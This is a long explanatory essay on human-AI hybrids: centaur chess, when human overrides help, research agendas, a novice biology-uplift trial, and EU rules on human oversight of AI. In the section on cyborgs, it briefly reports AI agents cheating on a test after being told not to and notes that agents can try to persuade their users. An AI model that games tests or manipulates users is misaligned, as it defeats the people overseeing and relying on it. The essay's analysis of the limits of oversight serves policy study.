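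Both readings can be right, because the engines that played "alone" also depended on people. Their owners had chosen the hardware and prepared the opening books. Because both sides had this help beforehand, the tournaments measured only the benefit of people stepping in during a game, and that benefit shrank to almost nothing.

But preparation could be automated too. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero, given only the rules and no opening book, started from random play and reached a superhuman level in chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi within 24 hours. People had designed the program, so their contribution had moved again, from chess preparation to AI research. AI companies are now trying to automate that research too.

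Draws also make any remaining human contribution hard to detect. If perfect play leads to a draw, as most experts expect, someone who improves on an almost perfect engine's play will gain hardly any points.

This problem is most obvious in correspondence chess, where players have days to think about a move. The main international federation allows engines, so players have both strong computers and time to add to the engine's analysis. In *Talking modern correspondence chess* (Nastasio, 2018), Wolff Morrow, a former US champion, said he was still using a computer from 2008. He studied opponents' past games, made the engine examine his own ideas and sometimes rejected the move it rated highest. He said that players who merely copied an engine could do fairly well but would not reach the top. Yet he also reported more and more draws, and predicted that this kind of centaur chess "won't last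 much longer". The federation has continued to hold championships, but a player who works for weeks to get a draw scores no more than one who gets a draw by copying an engine.

### Simulated centaurs

No human is now as strong as a top engine, so *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2025) simulated a more equal pair. One partner was Maia, a program that imitates strong amateurs, and the other was a version of Leela, an engine that learned by playing against itself. When the two programs disagreed about a move, a "manager" chose between their suggestions. Each team played 1,000 games against Stockfish, with a win worth one point and a draw half a point.

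| Who chose the moves | Average points per game |
|---|---|
| Leela alone | 0.35 |
| Maia alone | 0.40 |
| A strong engine as manager | 0.48–0.50 |
| A manager trained on game results | 0.54 |
| An "oracle" that tried out both moves | 0.80 |

The strong engine would have scored 0.94 by playing its own moves. As a manager, it could only pick one of two weaker players' suggestions, and it judged each suggestion as if it would play the rest of the game itself. The trained manager never saw the suggestions but learned from results which partner to trust in which kind of position, and this worked better than knowing a lot about chess. This fits Riedl and Weidmann's evidence that tracking what an AI can do is partly a separate skill from doing the task.

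Shoresh and Loewenstein then replaced Leela with stronger versions. Both realistic managers still produced synergy when the partners were slightly unequal, but neither did when the gap was larger. The oracle still produced a clear benefit. It chose the weaker partner's move only occasionally, which suggests that a few of the weaker partner's moves were valuable and that the other managers could not identify them.

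The oracle's score overstates what a person could achieve. It played out each option against a copy of the actual opponent before choosing, which nobody can do in a real game. Some of its advantage came from this preview rather than from knowing its partners' strengths. But real centaurs could do more than choose between two moves. For instance, they could ask an engine to search deeper.

### Overruling a machine that is rarely wrong

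The override condition becomes harder to meet as the gap between the partners grows. If the machine has error rate e, the person's overrides improve accuracy only when the person is more than (1 − e)/e times as likely to correct an error as to spoil a right answer, and this ratio rises steeply as e falls.

| Machine's error rate | Errors in 1,000 cases | How many times as likely the person must be to correct an error as to spoil a right answer | Most right answers the person can spoil, even if they catch every error |
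|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 200 | More than 4 | 25% |
| 2% | 20 | More than 49 | 2% |
| 0.2% | 2 | More than 499 | 0.2% |

Suppose a careful person checks 1,000 of a machine's answers and wrongly changes 1% of the right ones. If the machine's error rate is 20%, the person spoils 8 right answers and must correct at least 9 of the 200 errors for the pair to do better than the machine alone. If the error rate is 2%, they spoil about 10 and must correct at least half of the 20 errors. If it is 0.2%, they still spoil about 10, but there are only two errors to correct, so even if they correct both, the pair gets about eight more answers wrong than the machine would alone.

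A person who never intervenes does no harm but also adds nothing. Ciancarini and Pareschi call human intervention at this stage an "asymmetric error channel", because the person has few chances left to improve a decision and many to make it worse. They say people may still be useful for setting goals or handling exceptions.

The condition is easier to meet when the machine's errors are especially harmful, as with a missed tumour. If a machine's error would do 1,000 times as much harm as a wrongly changed answer, even the person in the last row of the table could be worth including, because they would only need to be about half as likely to correct an error as to spoil a right answer. A hospital or a power station may therefore need human checks long after a chess player would do better to accept every move the engine suggests.

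### One half improves much faster

Regan's *The New Chess World Champion* estimates that chess engines gained roughly 450 rating points in the 18 years after Deep Blue beat Kasparov. The best human rating rose by only about 60 points between 1990 and 2015. A centaur from 2015 therefore had a much stronger engine than one from 1998, but a human player of similar strength.

The imbalance is now growing faster in other kinds of work. METR tracks AI's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (METR, November 2026) reported that this horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold a year, on METR's largely software tasks. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on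 a newer, harder set of tasks.

Longer horizons could make it much harder for a person checking the work to improve on the AI alone. Suppose, as a simple model, that an AI is equally likely to fail in each hour's worth of a task. An AI with a one-hour horizon then fails half of all one-hour tasks, while one with a 27-hour horizon fails about 2.5% of them. A checker would break even with the first AI if they were as likely to correct an error as to spoil a right answer. To break even with the second, they would have to be about 38 times as likely to correct an error. The required ratio would have risen from 1 to about 38 in less than two years. Real tasks differ in difficulty and METR measured the two horizons on different tasks, so the figure is only a rough guide.

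Research is published too slowly to keep up with such changes. If the doubling time stayed at 3.6 months, an experiment published two years after its data were collected would have tested models with about a hundredth of the current time horizon. The consultants' trial with GPT-4 first appeared in 2023 and was published in a journal in 2026. Ciancarini and Pareschi note that research on language models often comes out quickly as preprints and conference papers, while studies of human behaviour may go through slower journals. The evidence on how people work with AI therefore tends to be older than the evidence on what AI can do. Ciancarini and Pareschi also found that only 7 of the 84 recent chess studies they reviewed tested for synergy, and none of the 7 involved a language model.

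### Have people always been cyborgs?

Clark argues in *Natural-Born Cyborgs* (2003) that people have always built tools into their thinking, which seems to support a more reassuring forecast. In *Cyborgization*, Grinin and Grinin trace artificial body parts to a wood and leather toe made in ancient Egypt between 950 and 710 BC. They consider almost everyone today "a bit of a cyborg", counting glasses, false nails and artificial teeth. They expect future implants to supplement the body rather than replace it, because most organs work well and it is cheaper to repair only the parts that fail.

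This history is a good guide to how people adapt to tools, come to depend on them and suffer when they lose them, as the users of the Argus II retinal implant did. But three thousand years of safe prostheses are a poor guide to whether people will stay in control of AI agents, because none of these older tools pursued goals or could get around their owners' instructions. The AI agents in Vaid's experiments cheated on a test after being told not to. Unlike glasses, AI agents can also try to persuade their users, and their developers can change them overnight.

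The definition is also too broad to support a forecast. If someone with false nails is a cyborg, so is nearly everyone who has lived in a society with tools, and their lives have turned out very differently.

### Choosing a comparison decides the answer

Forecasters often start with a class of similar past cases and look at how those turned out. For human-AI hybrids, the forecast depends largely on which class they choose.

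| Comparison | What happened to the people or parts | Could the machine or the whole do without them? |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | After more than 5,000 years, people still decide what to write | No, until language models |
| Chess engines | Within about 20 years, people added almost nothing during play | Yes |
| Corporations | People do the work but often have little say over the whole | No |
| Evolutionary transitions | Once-independent parts lost the ability to live alone | No |

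Someone who compares AI to writing will expect a long and fruitful partnership, while someone who compares it to chess engines will expect people to become unnecessary within a generation. The comparisons with corporations and evolutionary transitions suggest that people could remain necessary but lose control.

The last column helps to choose between these comparisons. Chess is the better one for jobs that AI can do from start to finish, because a chess engine can play a whole game by itself. Writing or the corporation is better for jobs that still need a person somewhere, because paper cannot finish a letter by itself and a company cannot run without staff. But a job that needs a person now may not need one as AI improves, and we can't tell from these comparisons when that will happen.

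There are also very few cases in which a machine first worked with people and then surpassed them. *Gwern about centaurs* (avturchin, 2018) reports the pseudonymous writer Gwern's claim that no useful combination of person and machine will last more than ten years. Whether chess fits this claim depends on when the ten years start. Centaurs were still slightly ahead in 2014, 16 years after León but only nine years after 2005, when, by Nastasio's account, engines had clearly overtaken the best human players. One reader of the post replied that games with limited options and full information are a weak basis for general claims. Doctors and managers, for example, rarely know everything relevant about a case.

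Even if every known case had ended the same way, a handful would leave much uncertainty. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for such situations, puts the chance that the next case follows the pattern at

(n + 1) / (n + 2)

after n cases that all did. Chess, shogi and Go would give 4/5, or 80%. This treats them as independent cases, but the same AlphaZero method mastered all three. They are more like one and a half cases than three.

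### Forecasts that have come due

In 1960 Licklider estimated how long his human-computer symbiosis would last. An Air Force study group expected that by 1980 machines would do much of the thinking on military problems alone. Licklider took this to leave about five years to develop the symbiosis and 15 years to use it, though he added that "the 15 may be 10 or 500".

The date of 1980 was far too early. People and computers still work together 46 years later, although AI can now do a good deal of the thinking alone. *Licklider 1960* (Karpathy, 2023) suggests that AI programs of the day, such as the General Problem Solver, must have felt like rapid progress. The range of 10 to 500 years has held up, but almost any history would have fitted a range that wide. In chess, people and computers made a useful partnership for somewhere between 15 and 20 years, close to Licklider's main guess. That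 is probably a coincidence, since he was not writing about chess.

Forecasts about Go were wrong in the other direction. In 2010 Chow expected people and computers to form strong partnerships in Go soon, when the best programs still needed a large handicap against top professionals. Around the beginning of 2015, Regan compared games by the number of steps in skill between a beginner and the world champion, and counted 14 for shogi and 25 for Go. A simple projection from past progress in chess implied that computers would catch up in Go 99 years after they did in shogi. Regan warned against relying on it, because better algorithms can bring sudden jumps. AlphaGo beat the leading professional Lee Sedol in March 2016, little more than a year later, and the partnerships Chow expected had hardly any time to develop.

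Experts in centaur chess did no better. In May 2017, the month Zor won the Ultimate Challenge, Kasparov was still confident that a centaur with the right operator could beat the best computers. A year later Morrow doubted that AlphaZero would even reach the semi-finals of the main engine championship. He also thought self-taught engines such as Leela could not catch up with the knowledge in correspondence players' databases, but Leela won the championship in 2019.

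Forecasts about brain implants have mostly been too optimistic. In April 2017 Elon Musk told the blog Wait But Why that Neuralink hoped to bring a product for severe brain injuries to market in about four years, and that healthy people might be able to use such devices in eight to ten years. Neuralink put its first implant into a person in 2024, and in 2026 its users were still patients in trials. Older implants that restore a lost sense have spread much further. Grinin and Grinin cite an estimate that by 2016 about 600,000 people had cochlear implants, which restore some hearing.

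Forecasts have been wrong in both directions, so people can't correct them by moving every date earlier or later. Licklider and Musk gave dates that were too early, while the projection for Go and Morrow's view of Leela assumed much slower progress than occurred. Software has sometimes improved suddenly, but implants need surgery, trials and approval, so the pace of AI is a poor guide to how fast implants will improve.

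### What the chess record still supports

Chess shows that synergy between a person and a machine can be real but temporary, and that people could easily fail to notice when it ends. An amateur with an engine played far better than the same amateur alone in 2005, and the difference was even larger in 2017. Augmentation kept growing while synergy shrank to almost nothing. An office that measured only augmentation would see the same steady improvement and miss when its staff stopped adding anything, so it would need to test for synergy again with each new model.

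People can also keep learning from a machine whose results their help no longer improves, and then make decisions without it. Kasparov describes how strong programs gave children a top-level opponent at home, and how Sergey Karjakin became a grandmaster at 12 in 2002. Ciancarini and Pareschi describe an experiment in which Schut and colleagues (2025) extracted ideas from AlphaZero that were missing from human games and taught them to four elite grandmasters, who then performed better.

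Chess also kept a place for people because ordinary tournaments ban engines during games, so a grandmaster can have a career without playing better than a chess engine on a phone. In freestyle chess, the rules allowed entrants to let an engine play for them, and many did. The ban works in ordinary tournaments because spectators want to watch people compete. Few customers care in the same way whether a person wrote their software or checked their insurance claim, so employers have less reason to keep people in those jobs once a machine working alone does them better.

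## What researchers and governments propose to study and regulate

Outside chess, whether people keep a useful part in hybrids will depend partly on what researchers measure and what governments require.

Several research agendas set out what to study. In 2020, Akata and colleagues described four challenges for hybrid intelligence: building machines that collaborate with people, adapt to them, behave responsibly and explain themselves. Tsvetkova and colleagues called in 2024 for a new sociology of humans and machines, which Yasseri and colleagues developed in 2026. Also in 2026, Hemmatian and colleagues listed priorities for research on mixed groups.

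The other two agendas come from AI safety. *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* (Curtis, Iyer and colleagues) collects proposals for studying AI together with the people and institutions around it. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, classifies what can go wrong when many AI agents interact.

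| Agenda | What it would measure | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Akata and colleagues | How well machines understand their human partners, adapt to them and explain themselves | When a person and a machine should not work together |
| Tsvetkova and colleagues | Results of groups of people, groups of machines and mixed groups | Cyborgs and recommendation systems |
| Yasseri and colleagues | Trust, reliance and authority, each separately and over long periods | Specific experiments to answer its questions |
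| Hemmatian and colleagues | How a group reaches its answer, as well as how good the answer is | Implants and other links to the body |
| Curtis and colleagues | Whether people can predict and correct an AI, and why accidents happen | By its own account, expertise in social justice, legal theory and international governance |
| Hammond and colleagues | Conflict, collusion and failed coordination between AI agents | Most benefits of such systems, and the alignment of single ones |

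### Where the agendas agree and conflict

All six assume that studying an AI system by itself misses much of what matters. Tsvetkova and Hemmatian both propose an experiment in which people, machines and mixed groups do the same task. Hemmatian and colleagues would vary only whether a member is a person or an AI, for instance by putting first one and then the other in the same central position of a network. They would also record how fast members agree and how often they make the same errors, because an accuracy score can hide these weaknesses.

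The agendas conflict over whether to design better hybrids or to decide where not to build them. Akata and colleagues ask how to build systems that augment people, but not which tasks would be better without a hybrid. That omission made more sense in 2020, when they could still write that AI fell short on general knowledge and common sense, so a person had something obvious to add. Hammond and colleagues start from failures and say they almost entirely neglect the benefits. They consider restricting some multi-agent systems, but leave open what the restrictions should be and whether they are feasible. A hospital deciding whether to pair its doctors with a diagnostic AI would need to know both the benefits and the harms, preferably from the same trial.

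Researchers also disagree about whether an AI's explanations help the people using it. Akata and colleagues wrote that explanations consistently increase users' trust in studies and help them judge whether an algorithm is right. The 2024 meta-analysis of human-AI experiments found that explanations made no difference overall. Ahmed, Anni and Rony (2026), in *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration*, say detailed explanations can backfire because overloaded staff take mental shortcuts and accept the AI's answer.

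Curtis and colleagues suggest two tests of an AI's explanations that are more useful than measuring trust. Researchers could check whether people who have read an explanation can predict what the AI will do when a detail of the case changes, and whether the person and the AI together then do better than either alone. An explanation that raises trust without improving people's predictions or the pair's performance has only made the AI more persuasive.

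Tsvetkova and colleagues want policymakers to protect the diversity of machines, since similar trading algorithms can all sell at the same moment. But Hammond and colleagues report an experiment in which diversity caused failures. They trained one language model on American driving rules, under which drivers pull over to the right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, under which they pull over to the left. Together the two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. Diversity can still be worth protecting among traders, who should differ about what a share is worth, even though drivers need to agree on which way to pull over.

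Disasters rarely happen in experiments, so Curtis and colleagues also want investigators to study real accidents, using record-keeping that organisations set up in advance. They borrow methods from safety engineering for finding harmful interactions between parts as well as broken parts. In the fatal Uber crash of 2018, for example, switching off the car's emergency braking was much more dangerous because the safety driver was looking at a phone.

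### Testing a model together with its users

Most AI benchmarks still leave users out. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* that this steers developers towards replacing people, because researchers usually call a problem solved once an AI working alone beats a human. They want benchmarks for human-AI teams that measure the quality of the work, the effects on the person (such as learning and mental effort), and how well the partners communicate and recover from misunderstandings.

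A test of the model alone can't detect some of these differences, because it gives the model the same score however people use it. Kulveit and colleagues describe a study by Chen and Chan (2024) in which people wrote with a language model. Non-experts produced work closer to the experts' standard when the model commented on drafts, but experts did worse when it wrote the drafts, because they stuck too closely to its text.

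Testing people and models together takes much more work than running an automated benchmark. Researchers need to find participants who resemble the real users and give them time to learn where the AI fails. They have to randomly choose who gets the AI, stop the others from using it, and find graders who don't know which group did the work. The model has to stay the same throughout, although companies may release a better one before the trial ends.

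Kulveit and colleagues propose three levels of testing. Every model would first take cheap tests on its own, promising designs would then be tested with simulated users, and only systems close to release would be tested with real participants. They admit that simulated users, which are AI models imitating people, probably show too little fatigue, bias and variety. This is a serious limitation for safety, because tired reviewers are especially likely to miss an AI's errors.

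*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* points out that doctors, teachers and lawyers often know which effects on people matter, but may lack the technical skills to build a benchmark. Hammond and colleagues expect commercial secrecy to be an obstacle to testing several companies' agents together, and suggest that government AI safety institutes could help companies coordinate.

### What trials with novices found

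Research on AI misuse already takes the user into account. Kulveit and colleagues note that tests of whether AI could help someone make a biological weapon in effect test a human-AI team, and that testing the AI alone would greatly underestimate the risk.

It can also overestimate the risk. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. The participants had eight weeks to work alone on laboratory tasks that together model how to make a virus from its genetic sequence. All of them could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use leading language models with the companies' safety classifiers turned off.

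Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did somewhat better at growing cells (69% succeeded, compared with 55%), and a larger share of them reached 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. But the models often gave wrong genetic sequences and recommended wrong materials, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. Leading models had outperformed experts on written biology benchmarks, so anyone judging by those scores alone would have expected a much larger benefit.

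The trial is weak evidence that AI was safe in novices' hands. So few people finished that the true completion rate with AI could plausibly be anywhere from a quarter of the rate without it to 2.6 times as high. A trial would need about 320 people in each group, four times as many as this one had, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the completion rate from 6.6%. The trial also used models from mid-2025, and AI has improved a great deal since.

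Hong and colleagues did not test AI alone because a language model cannot do physical work. Testing AI alone would be easier for work at a computer, such as the tasks in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026). In that study, 10 people without a science background answered written questions and 47 people with one did longer coding tasks. The score of a model working alone would help regulators distinguish a model that needs a capable user from one that can do the work by itself. In the first case, they can concentrate on who has access to the model, but in the second, a user's lack of skill no longer protects anyone.

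### Why so few studies compare all three

Only about one in eleven comparisons in the 2026 meta-analysis included a score for the AI alone. Cost can't be the main reason the others left it out, because running the model alone is usually the cheapest part of an experiment.

A more likely reason is that most researchers want to know whether AI helps people, which they can test with only two groups, one with AI and one without. Even Kulveit and colleagues mainly ask how much more people can achieve with AI, although they also ask whether the team can do what neither partner could do alone. A benchmark built only around their main question would reward augmentation even without synergy.

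Testing an AI "alone" is also harder than it sounds, because somebody has to write its instructions. If a researcher spends a week perfecting them, the AI's score reflects a good deal of human work. If the AI gets only the short task description that participants saw, its score may be unfairly low. Researchers could report both scores. The difference would show how much the instructions contributed, and writing instructions is one of the things a person adds to a human-AI pair.

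### Laws on brain data

Governments have mostly regulated brain implants and headsets by protecting the data these devices record. Chile amended its constitution in October 2021 to protect brain activity and information drawn from it. In August 2023, Chile's Supreme Court ordered the American company Emotiv to delete the brain data it had collected from Guido Girardi, a former senator who used one of its headsets. The case shows that a court can enforce such a right. But Girardi had campaigned for the amendment, and few ordinary users would take a foreign company to court over a headset. Deleting the data also doesn't undo any leak that has already happened.

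In the United States, several states have added neural data to their privacy laws. Colorado's law took effect in August 2024, California's in January 2025, Montana's in October 2025 and Connecticut's in July 2026. How much they protect depends on the definitions:

- Colorado covers neural data only if a company uses them, or intends to use them, to identify someone. A company that decodes a person's mood without trying to identify them may fall outside the law.
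- California leaves out anything that a company infers from non-neural information, such as a guess about someone's mood based on their typing.
- Connecticut covers only the central nervous system, which leaves out a wristband that reads nerve signals in the arm. Colorado and California include those signals.

Laws like these could limit the sale of recordings from headsets and implants. They do less for employees who feel unable to refuse a headset at work.

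UNESCO's member states addressed that problem in their Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology, adopted in November 2025. It warns against using neurotechnology to monitor productivity at work and advises against non-medical use by children. The recommendation isn't binding, so it will protect workers only where governments turn it into law.

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI that infers people's emotions at work or in schools, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act does not count fatigue as an emotion, and it lists systems that detect tiredness in professional pilots as an example of what the ban does not cover. It also excludes military uses. Headphones that track the mental fitness of service members, like those the US Air Force is studying, would therefore be legal in Europe too.

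China has paid more attention to what the devices are for. Its science ministry's ethics guidelines, published in February 2024, distinguish implants that restore lost abilities from those that enhance healthy people. They allow some research on enhancement, such as improving attention or memory, if it is strictly regulated and has a clear benefit. Trial evidence supports this caution because no implant has yet given a healthy person an advantage worth the surgery. The guidelines leave much to the researchers and ethics committees who apply them, and "clear benefit" could mean anything from a better score in one laboratory session to years of better work.

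Users of the Argus II retinal implant lost technical support for their devices, which privacy rules would not have prevented. A regulator could require companies to set aside money for repairs before they implant anything, and to deposit their software and designs with a third party who could take over support. This would make implants more expensive, but it would address a harm that has already happened.

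### Does a person in the loop make AI safe?

The European Union has gone furthest in requiring people to oversee AI. Article 14 of its AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess borrowers. Developers must design these systems so that overseers can understand their limits, interpret and override their output, and stop them. Organisations that use them must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

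These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

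Article 14 requires that people be able to correct the AI, but not evidence that they improve the results. The experiments give little reason to assume that they will, because pairs do worse on average than the better partner alone, and the override condition gets harder to meet as the AI improves. A company could follow the article carefully and still make more mistakes than the AI would have made by itself.

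Under the Act, overseers should also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine, though awareness may not be enough to prevent it. Advice did not remove people's bias against bots in the prisoner's dilemma, and a warning about automation bias in a training course may not work either.

Overseers also see only what the system shows them. Hemmatian and colleagues describe an "escalation funnel", in which AI handles routine cases and passes the hard ones to a person. Suppose an AI decides 1,000 cases and gets 50 wrong. It sends an official the 100 cases it rates least certain, which include 30 of the errors. Even if the official corrects all 30, the other 20 remain, because the AI rated those cases as more certain and didn't send them.

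People's formal authority over an AI can differ from their authority in practice. Yasseri and colleagues compare two offices that use the same AI to allocate work. In one, staff can question its suggestions and a manager decides whether to adopt them. In the other, the suggestions take effect unless an employee justifies overriding them. People can overrule the AI in both offices, but having to justify it gives those in the second a good reason not to, which an inspector would miss by checking only whether an override exists.

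A stop button also has limits, because people can be too slow to press it. In the flash crash of 2010, it took an automatic rule to halt trading in time. Hammond and colleagues include such circuit breakers among the possible restrictions on systems of many agents. People can control systems this fast better by setting the rule in advance than by watching a screen.

Article 14 has a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely, for example from camera footage. At least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions for police and border control. If each checker wrongly accepts 20% of false matches and their mistakes are independent, both will accept only 4% of them. But two people who compare the same blurred image with the same lookalike will often make the same mistake, so the second check adds little.

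There are good reasons to keep a person involved even if accuracy does not improve. Someone who has lost a benefit may want an official who can listen, consider facts that the AI never received and change the decision. The official needs enough time and real authority to do this. Without them, Hemmatian and colleagues warn, the official may become a "moral crumple zone", blamed for the system's errors while the system stays the same.

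Regulators could use the delay to make the duty testable. They could require organisations to mix cases with known answers, including some that the AI got wrong, into the overseers' normal work. About 100 of these errors would be enough to estimate, to within ten percentage points, the share that overseers catch. If the AI is wrong 2% of the time, it would take 5,000 ordinary cases to collect that many errors. Organisations would also have to count how often overseers overturn right answers, since someone who rejects everything would catch every error. They would need to repeat the test as models and staff change. If the overseers failed, the organisation could give them more time, divide the work differently or stop using the AI for that decision.
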